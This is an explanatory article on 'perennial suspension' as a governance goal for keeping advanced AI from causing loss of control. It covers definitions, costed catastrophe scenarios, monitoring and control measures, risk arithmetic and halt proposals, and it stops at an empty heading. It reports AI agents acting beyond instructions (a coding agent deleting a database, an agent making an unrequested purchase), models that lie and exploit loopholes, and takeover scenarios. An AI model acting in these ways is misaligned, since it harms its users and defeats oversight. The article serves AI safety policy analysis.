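# Perennial suspension as a governance goal for advanced AI

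## What perennial suspension means

Perennial suspension is the goal of preventing advanced AI from causing loss of control for as long as it is in a position to do so. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People who adopt the goal accept that highly capable systems may one day be in a position to cause this. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025) introduced the term. It is a report for policymakers by four researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models can deceive people and evade safety tests.

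Their wording varies. In the executive summary, they want society to hold a "state of vulnerability" in suspension, meaning a condition in which a system has, or could get, enough capability, access and authority to cause loss of control (LoC) if something goes wrong. Later they write of holding an AI system "in a perennial state of suspension vis-à-vis LoC materializing". They want loss of control suspended, and the system may go on running, although the first part of that phrase could suggest switching it off. The measures they propose include monitoring and limits on what a system can affect, which would have little point if the system were off.

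The term "suspended LoC" also covers any situation in which loss of control is coming but has not yet happened. Safeguards may be preventing it, or a system may be quietly accumulating resources without any visible effect so far. People living through such a period may not know which of these explains the calm, but a policy can only aim at the safeguards.

"Perennial suspension" could equally describe keeping the dangerous systems themselves switched off, withdrawn or restricted permanently. But suspending a system is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent the outcome. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to balance its grid. If a regulator lets the system run but requires an engineer to approve every switching command, the system cannot black out the region as long as the engineer's check holds. If the regulator instead orders the company to turn the system off, but a company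 across the border keeps running the same model with full authority over a connected grid, the model could still cause the blackout.

The two policies overlap, since withdrawing a system is one way to prevent what it might do. Apollo Research's own summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks avoiding or delaying the state of vulnerability first, which can mean forgoing some deployments. It ranks perennial suspension second, for a society that has reached that state anyway.

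How far anyone can suspend a system depends on where it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines deployment as putting an AI system into operational use. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a system inside the company, before or without public release. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall the copies.

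### Three definitions of loss of control

Policymakers mostly work from two texts, which disagree. One is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies sign up to it voluntarily, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described its safety chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The other text is the International AI Safety Report, which has changed its definition between editions.

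The Code describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its full definition, reprinted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also names possible sources such as misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend), deception and self-replication. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report defined loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the last part to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", although their glossary keeps the old wording.

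Whether loss of control has already happened depends on which definition is used. Stix and colleagues give two cases from 2025. A coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. On a literal reading of the Code, both cases count because nobody was reliably directing either system, so the goal of perennial suspension had failed before anyone named it. Neither case counts under either edition of the Safety Report, because the people involved regained control easily.

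Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters cannot have meant this, because the Code lists loss of control among "systemic risks". The argument looks sound, since the Code's glossary gives priority to the definitions in the EU's AI Act, and the Act reserves "systemic risk" for risks with a significant impact on the Union market that can spread at scale. One unwanted purchase falls far short of that definition. The same small failure across millions of users might meet it, so the legal wording sets a minimum scale of harm but doesn't define it exactly.

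The definitions also differ on disasters that people could eventually end. Suppose that stopping a system meant shutting down and replacing servers on which hospitals depend. People could regain control, but only by causing terrible harm. Stix and colleagues found it unclear whether the 2025 wording covered such a case. The 2026 wording clearly does. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme of emergency response on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Where it is extremely costly, governments need plans for containing and neutralising the system. Where it is impossible, no response will help, and only earlier work to make systems and infrastructure harder to exploit is useful. A society that pursues perennial suspension under the 2026 definition therefore has to prevent recoverable disasters as well as permanent ones.

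Loss of control has no generally accepted definition, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and the paper notes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail would technically qualify. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broad test close to the Code's, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter to "active" loss of control, where a system's own behaviour undermines oversight. They deal separately with "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them.

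*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a more basic complaint. It argues that the existing literature, including the Playbook, never defines control, and that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The first claim is fair to the Playbook but less fair to Bengio and colleagues, whose glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. The second is harder to answer. If an AI system wrecks a country's institutions and then stops working, nothing is left operating outside human control, but the people there may have lost control of a great deal.

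### How the Playbook sorted the literature

Stix and colleagues looked at how other industries define loss of control and found little that helped. The term can mean a departure from the intended flight path in aviation, unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity, and a skid in the car industry. So they turned from definitions to detailed scenarios, to see what researchers have in mind when they describe loss of control.

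The researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and applied three filters. First, a passage had to give a causal explanation of an outcome, as either a story or a detailed argument. Second, it had to fit at least one of four definitions, which came from the Code, the 2025 Safety Report, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities. Forty scenarios passed both filters. Third, the outcome had to be specific enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost, which left 12 scenarios. Eight of these describe severe harm that people could still contain, and four describe human extinction.

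| Scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks other computers, runs copies of itself and steals billions | $3 billion | Bounded |
| An email assistant slowly makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Bounded |
| AI systems in charge of power grids impose blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Bounded |
| Military AI systems escalate a US–Chinese confrontation | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
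| A security AI locks administrators out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorist groups release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| Humanity has to shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

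The right-hand column uses the Playbook's three-degree scale. **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain, such as the wiped database. **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the main case. Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the last two degrees, so those are the ones perennial suspension is meant to prevent.

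Stix and colleagues set the threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They adjusted for inflation a figure from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, but they chose the higher number. The choice doesn't affect any of the 12 scenarios, since even the least costly, at $3 billion, exceeds both thresholds.

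Stix and colleagues also infer from the absence of less costly scenarios that loss of control, as researchers use the term, does not extend to small events. That inference seems weak. People who write scenarios about AI catastrophe tend to leave out smaller events, and 28 of the 40 scenarios had already been excluded because nobody could put a price on them. Extinction, as Stix and colleagues point out, is unusually easy to price. They did it by averaging an estimate of the world's total wealth with an older figure based on $50,000 per life.

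A more serious weakness lies in the measurement. Stix and colleagues describe each scenario along two dimensions: severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both. On each axis a scenario's position is

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

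where the denominator stands for $550 trillion, roughly the price of extinction. The $1.4 billion threshold comes out at 62. Because one number supplies both coordinates, every scenario has to fall on the diagonal, and the graph has no room for a terrible event that people could stop within an hour, or for a mild one that they could never stop.

The two least costly scenarios illustrate the problem. The email assistant scores about 66 on both axes and the self-copying hacker about 64, so the graph ranks the email assistant as harder to interrupt. But the email assistant's score is based only on a guess at the medical bills if one extra percentage point of American adults, or 2.74 million people, had an anxiety disorder, at $2,305 each. Its makers could presumably have changed the product once they noticed the problem, whereas the hacking system spreads copies of itself and empties the bank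 accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. The email assistant would hardly count as loss of control under the 2026 definition, but it is on the list because a scenario needed to fit only one of the four definitions.

Stix and colleagues defend the shortcut as roughly right for the scenarios they plotted, and they suggest future research on cases where severity and persistence diverge. Those cases matter most for perennial suspension, because persistence determines whether people can still reverse a failure.

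Bounded loss of control matches "extremely costly" in the 2026 definition more closely than strict loss of control matches "impossible". Gruetzemacher observes that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, and could instead leave humanity alive but marginalised for good. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their review because they saw no reliable way to price it, and they list how to quantify it when people survive as an open question. Their general description of strict loss of control as severe and permanent could include such a future, but none of their 12 scenarios is an example of one.

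### The measures for maintaining it

For keeping loss of control suspended, Stix and colleagues propose defence in depth, an arrangement of several safeguards in which the others still stand if one fails. They name three governance measures:

- threat modelling, which means working out concretely how a given deployment could go wrong
- policies that describe which deployments are acceptable
- wide-reaching emergency response plans that are easy to put into action

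The technical measures are also three:

- rigorous testing before deployment, designed around the threats identified for that setting
- control measures that limit what a system can do to the world around it
- close monitoring by people and by other AI systems

The Playbook presents these six as a minimum. It says that none is sufficient alone and that the list should change as better methods appear. A comprehensive account of what suspension requires is outside its scope, and its questions for future research include which safeguards against loss of control are "appropriate and effective".

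## The argument for holding loss of control in suspension

Stix and colleagues argue for perennial suspension in the third chapter of the Playbook. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely loss of control is. It has five steps:

1. AI capabilities will probably keep growing, and so will the economic and strategic rewards for giving AI systems more authority in more sensitive settings.
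2. Society will therefore probably reach a state of vulnerability, either because people give an AI system the access it would need to cause loss of control or because the system obtains that access itself.
3. In a state of vulnerability, one catalyst is enough to cause loss of control. A catalyst is a malfunction, either misalignment or something else.
4. Nobody can show in advance that no catalyst will ever occur.
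5. Society should therefore act as if loss of control could happen but has not happened yet, and should try to keep it from happening.

### How society becomes vulnerable

Whether an AI system could cause loss of control depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. Stix and colleagues divide these surroundings into three parts. The deployment context is what people use the system for and the setting they use it in. Affordances are the tools and connections it can use to affect the world, such as internet access. Permissions are what its operators authorise it to do with them. An AI system that can only send forecasts to a power grid's engineers is much less dangerous than the same system with authority to operate the grid's switches.

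The Playbook advises operators to grant only the affordances and permissions a task requires. But it predicts that this restraint will weaken, because systems with more access are more useful and because companies and countries compete. People may then grant dangerous access because they misjudge a system, accept the danger for the benefits or fear falling behind. An AI system may also gain access that nobody meant to give it, for example by exploiting a software flaw.

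An operator who keeps a system under strict limits might therefore still be in a state of vulnerability without knowing it, if the system could break those limits. Stix and colleagues say they don't know when society will cross the threshold, but they expect individuals and countries, and potentially the whole world, to enter this state.

Stix and colleagues are predicting human choices, and people could choose differently. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for an internationally coordinated halt, which would keep the world out of the dangerous condition altogether. Stix and colleagues call avoidance "implausible given economic and strategic pressures", yet they put it first in their closing advice. They can consistently hold both positions if delay, or having fewer systems in a position to do harm, counts as a partial success.

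### What counts as a catalyst

Stix and colleagues use "pure malfunction" for any malfunction that is not misalignment. Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. When users asked about one very rare string of letters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. The string had hardly ever appeared in its training data, and the model failed in a way that nobody had foreseen. It was not pursuing a goal of its own.

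Solving alignment would therefore not be enough. Even if the AI system running the grid has exactly the same goals as its operators, it could act on meter readings that were accurate ten minutes ago and switch off a line that the region now needs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists such outdated feedback among the ways control can fail, along with a broken connection between the controller and the thing it controls, and an intervention that interrupts a multi-step operation and leaves the system corrupted. None of these failures requires a bad goal. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the Safety Report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely.

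However, the argument requires a malfunction serious enough to cause loss of control, and most are not. The models that misread a rare string gave a strange answer and did no further harm. The argument seems convincing partly because it is easy to confuse two meanings of "catalyst". If the word means any malfunction, catalysts are almost certain to occur, but one is not enough to cause loss of control. One is enough by definition if the word means a malfunction that does cause loss of control in a vulnerable society, but nobody knows how often those occur.

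Misalignment also seems more dangerous than other malfunctions once something has gone wrong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* focuses on systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable. A grid controller working from old data won't try to stop engineers from repairing it. It could still cause a disaster that is extremely costly to reverse, which is enough for bounded loss of control, but it is harder to see how it could cause extinction.

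Safety engineers offer some support for the idea that a dangerous condition can exist before anything triggers it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* says that a control system can become inadequate well before anything fails, after which it is "often only a matter of time" before some event exposes the weakness. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, it warns against addressing only the event that set off an accident, and advises investigators to look for the organisational reasons why the controls were badly designed or had deteriorated. For AI, this suggests putting more effort into reducing vulnerability than into listing possible catalysts, since the list will never be complete.

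### Why every change reopens the question

A system that has run safely for a year may still become unsafe. Its developer may update the model, its operator may add a new tool, or a company may start using it for a different job. Stix and colleagues argue that after each change society again faces the question of whether this system, in this setting, will cause loss of control. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" unless someone can guarantee that the probability of a catalyst is zero.

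The change can also happen outside the AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes cases where an output is safe in isolation but creates a vulnerability when combined with the existing state of another system. Suppose the grid controller always reroutes power through a certain substation in a storm, and this has always worked. If the substation's owner installs new software that shuts down under sudden load, the same decision could cause a blackout. The company running the AI may never hear about the new software.

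Danger can also build up when nothing changes. Researchers on existential risk distinguish state risk from step risk, terms that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition, such as exposure to asteroid strikes. Step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Gan (2026) uses both in an economic model of AI development in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's model, state risk accrues every month because an AI in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk accrues with each gain in capability, however quickly it comes.

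The dice metaphor covers only the risk that comes with changes. A society that stopped updating its AI systems would avoid most of that risk but would still face the risk from systems already running.

### From uncertainty to precaution

Stix and colleagues divide the future of a vulnerable society into branches. On one branch, no catalyst ever occurs and loss of control never happens. On the others, it happens immediately or later. They judge the safe branch "highly improbable" and say that most pathways lead to loss of control. But the probability of an outcome doesn't depend on how many branches lead to it. A house can burn down today, burn down later or never burn down, and most houses never do, even though two of the three branches end in fire.

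The fact that nobody can rule out loss of control does not mean it will happen, so Stix and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, the principle in its general form is that people should take measures against a harm even when they are uncertain whether it will occur. One version recommends precautionary defaults, which are cautious assumptions that regulators use until they have better information. For example, toxicologists usually set a limit for humans by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100, without claiming that humans are 100 times as sensitive.

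The Playbook's conclusion is reasonable as a default of this kind, because society can prepare for loss of control without believing that it is coming. But Stix and colleagues sometimes write as if the default were a forecast. In their executive summary, they say that society will very probably encounter a loss of control *threat*, but in their conclusion they call it "implausible for society not to eventually face a LoC outcome". Precaution cannot support this second, stronger claim. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, draws a more modest conclusion from similar premises: nothing guarantees that people could disable a runaway system, so they should take the possibility of losing control seriously.

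Precaution also needs its own defence. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed four conditions under which it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Three of them seem to hold here, at least roughly. One is that decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, and according to Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Another is that the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and extinction is clearly one. The third is that the danger is realistic.

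The evidence for loss of control is moderate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. Six properties, including strategic deception, received the same grade. The evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned against it. No study convincingly showed that its results would apply to real deployments. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about newer ones. It concludes that weak evidence of a possibly irreversible danger justifies investment in better tests, but not dismissal or short-term alarm.

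Gardiner's remaining condition is that decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk. This fits badly with the first step of the Playbook's argument, that the gains will be so attractive that people will keep giving AI systems more access. The best reply is that a company's eagerness for profit doesn't show that the profit is worth a risk to everyone, and that some losses may be so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reply works well for extinction, but less well for a bounded disaster costing $3 billion, which a large enough benefit could plausibly outweigh.

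In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection. He argues that a strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who withdraws the grid controller might cause the blackout they meant to prevent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders answer that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes.

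Even so, the principle does not by itself lead to perennial suspension. If people should assume that a vulnerable society will lose control, the cautious choice is to end the vulnerability, by switching the dangerous systems off or taking away their access. Keeping them running behind safeguards makes sense only if ending the vulnerability is impossible or would do more harm. That could happen, since *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that shutting AI down might disrupt civilisation once it is part of power grids, communications and finance. So the argument supports perennial suspension as a second choice, which is also how Apollo Research ranks it.

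### Whether suspension can be endless

Stix and colleagues define suspended loss of control as a state in which loss of control "will occur at a future point, but hasn't yet". Taken literally, this definition makes perennial suspension contradictory. If safeguards prevent loss of control forever, then it was never going to occur, so it was never suspended in this sense.

The diagram of branches has the same problem. Its safe branch requires that no catalyst ever occurs, and every other branch ends in loss of control. Suppose an AI system becomes misaligned, but its safeguards hold and its operator retires it ten years later without a disaster. Perennial suspension is meant to achieve this outcome, but the diagram has no branch for it.

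Both problems disappear if "will" means "would, if the safeguards lapsed". A dam can suspend a flood in this sense for as long as people maintain it. Stix and colleagues seem to mean this when they advise people to act as if loss of control "could materialize, but has not yet". The third step must then change too, so that a catalyst is enough to cause loss of control only where no safeguard stops it.

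Success remains hard to recognise under the repaired definition. People relying on AI safeguards may not be able to inspect them and see the danger they hold back, as engineers can with a dam and the water behind it.

### Losing control without a malfunction

According to Stix and colleagues, loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how it might happen without one. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. If AI systems do most of the work, a state could raise its revenue by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not.

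Kulveit and colleagues think this scenario could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. No system seizes power, and no single event triggers the loss. They say that aligning individual systems is not sufficient to prevent it. The six measures in the Playbook would not help much either, since testing and monitoring are meant to detect systems that misbehave.

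The simplest reply is that the Playbook doesn't cover such cases, since its argument concerns events with a catalyst. This reply preserves the argument but narrows the goal, because a society could keep loss of control in suspension, in the Playbook's sense, while people gradually lost their influence.

Another reply is that gradual disempowerment is less likely than it sounds. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. New technologies have often provoked resistance, and Jedlička expects AI to cause major social conflict that could slow, divert or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that resistance in one area is difficult because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and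 culture. Jedlička shows that society could follow a different path from the one they describe, but does not show that opposition would succeed.

It also matters how much influence people would have to lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back, so depending on AI systems or temporarily delegating decisions to them is not enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control as a matter of degree. People are in control to the extent that they can set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and they can lose it over small matters while keeping it over larger ones. If so, gradual disempowerment may have no clear starting point, and a policy triggered only by a catalyst could take effect too late. The claim that loss of control requires a malfunction is plausible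 for AI systems that escape or resist oversight, but not for every way people could lose control.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A goal with no end date has to survive many years of risk, and even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose that in each year there is a probability $p$ of loss of control, and that the years are independent. The chance of $N$ safe years in a row is then

$$(1-p)^N$$

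Nobody has measured $p$, and tests cannot measure such small rates directly. All the rates in this section are illustrations.

| Illustrative yearly risk | Chance of 50 safe years | Chance of 100 safe years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 61% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1% every year | 95% | 90% | 0 |
| 1/100, then 1/101, then 1/102, and so on | 66% | 50% | 0 |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

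Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes failure certain in the long run. A yearly risk of 0.1% leaves a good chance of surviving a century, but the chance of survival falls below one half after about 690 years. If the risk instead halves every year, most of the danger comes at the beginning, and a society that gets through the first decade is almost certain to remain safe.

The third row shows that a falling risk is not always enough. There the risk falls every year and approaches zero, but it falls too slowly. The chance of $N$ safe years is $99/(99+N)$, which also approaches zero. As long as no single year is certain to end in disaster, the general condition is

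$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n) > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p_n < \infty$$

Society has some chance of never failing only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. For small risks, that chance is roughly $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the total. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total is 2% and the chance of never failing is about 98%.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) applies this reasoning to anything that might last forever, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. It converts an endless, shrinking risk into an equivalent number of years at the starting rate. A risk that halves every year is equivalent to about two years at the starting rate. If the risk starts at 1% a year, the chance of survival is about 98% in both cases, since $0.99^2$ is about 0.98.

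The yearly risk of losing control depends on how often people update their AI systems. If each update carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of loss of control, 50 updates a year would add up to a yearly risk of about 0.5%. To keep the sum of these risks finite, society would have to make fewer updates over time or make each one safer.

So far the calculation has treated failures as independent, which they may not be. Eubanks considers someone who stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year. If this person adds one drive a year and replaces any that break, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys every drive at once, such as a comet strike, the chance of lasting forever falls to zero.

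Defence in depth is also weaker when safeguards share a flaw. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Adding a 1% chance of a shared flaw that disables all of them raises the combined failure rate to about 1.1%, eleven times as high, and a fourth safeguard with the same flaw would hardly help. Monitoring an AI system with a copy of the same model could create such a flaw, since both might make the same mistake.

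Correlation between years can instead make a long safe period more likely. Suppose experts think the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is 1%, but the chance of 100 safe years is 57%, compared with 37% if the risk were known to be 1% every year, because in half of the possible cases there was never any danger. This is another reason why "nobody can rule it out" does not mean "it will happen". After 50 safe years, the probability that the risk was always zero would have risen from 50% to 73%. But that inference assumes that the risk stays the same, and a safe record from old systems is weaker evidence about new ones.

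### Existential security

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a similar long-term goal in his book *The Precipice*: existential security, where existential risk "is low and stays low". Michael Aird's essay *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's example. If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

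Ord proposes a risk budget for humanity's entire future, which each generation should use sparingly. He calls zero risk an impossible target and warns that pursuing it could be counterproductive. A risk budget seems a better standard for perennial suspension than a guarantee that no catalyst will ever occur, which Stix and colleagues themselves think nobody can give. Aird summarises Ord as requiring that risk either trends downwards indefinitely or is extremely low and stable. The third row of the table shows that a downward trend is not sufficient, so the requirement has to be a limit on total risk. Aird also observes that a constant risk can be acceptable if the future is finite. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

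Existential security covers every danger that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, including pandemics and nuclear war. Perennial suspension covers only dangers from AI, but it also includes preventing disasters from which humanity would recover, so a society could achieve either goal without the other.

Ord also explains how risk might keep falling without ever-increasing effort. Some work, such as building institutions that manage new dangers, reduces the risk in every later period. Gan's model similarly assumes that AI safety knowledge reduces all later risk, which makes early research especially valuable. But Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level of capability. Perennial suspension doesn't assume the danger ends, so safety knowledge would have to keep pace with new systems indefinitely.

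That could be difficult, because people usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, that existential risks don't allow this, since there is no next time after a catastrophe. He added that institutions that assume they must not fail even once may overreach and limit humanity's potential in a different way. Loss of control leaves a little more room for learning, because people can study a wiped database or a day-long blackout and correct the safeguards that failed.

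## Three other goals: halting, pacing and resilience

The main rivals to perennial suspension as a goal are halting, pacing and resilience. Supporters of a halt want nobody to build the most dangerous systems until people know how to make them safe. Supporters of pacing want companies to keep building more capable systems, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Supporters of resilience expect some failures whatever anyone does, and want society to be able to absorb them. A government could pursue parts of all four goals at once, but they rest on different beliefs about how AI will develop, and they sometimes conflict.

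### The case for a halt

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty under which no country would build artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

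Their case starts with how developers make AI. An automated training process shapes a modern system's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, instead of a person writing it line by line. Nobody can reliably read those numbers to find out what goals the system has, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

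They do not claim to know that disaster would follow, but they say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, which they consider far too high. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. If this is right, the precautionary argument for perennial suspension supports a halt at least as well, because under a halt society would not have to keep a superintelligence in check.

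*Taking control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system, and a multinational consortium to oversee the most advanced work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. The MIRI plan describes how governments could carry out such a prohibition.

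### How a halt would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in nearly every other country by offering benefits such as access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, imposing sanctions. Scher and colleagues think that China's participation and enforcement in other countries are both essential. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

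*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty whose preamble follows that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the draft's first article, each country promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so.

The limits are deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Countries would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, approve and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller ones alone. The ceiling is below the roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations already used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The halt would restrict the making of new systems without suspending existing ones, so companies could keep running the models they had. They could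 also go on developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, governments would first locate the world's AI chips. They would combine sales and supply records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies make them.

Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to these facilities and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

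Rough arithmetic helps explain the limit of 16 chips. If each chip manages $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in practice, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about two weeks to reach $10^{22}$ operations, where approval is required, and about four years to reach $10^{24}$, where the ban begins.

Controls on chips would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After $t$ years, matching a run that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would need only

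$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^{t}}$$

operations. That figure drops to $10^{22}$ when $3^t = 100$, which is after about 4.2 years. By then anyone could train a model at today's ceiling without asking permission, while an approved run at the ceiling would match one of $10^{26}$ today. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. So the treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

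### Checking compliance and ending the halt

Banned research is harder to find than a data centre. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures that governments could take, but says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

Eight of them target secret projects. They include interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher models the rewards on those of an American financial regulator, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Another 12 apply to companies that have declared themselves to inspectors. AI systems could scan these companies' code for forbidden work, and auditors could work on site permanently, as inspectors have done full time in every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The remaining eight would verify what declared chips are doing or keep dangerous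 algorithms and AI capable of research from spreading.

Some of the precedents offer limited reassurance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no country has ever used this power. Scher also acknowledges that scientists have not shown that polygraphs screen people reliably.

If a country broke the treaty openly, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting its work in other ways. As a last resort, the draft treaty allows cyber operations, chip seizures and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware.

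The halt would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Perennial suspension, by contrast, has no conditions for ending. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the halt: alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence, governments have strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project builds the AI.

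### Objections to a halt

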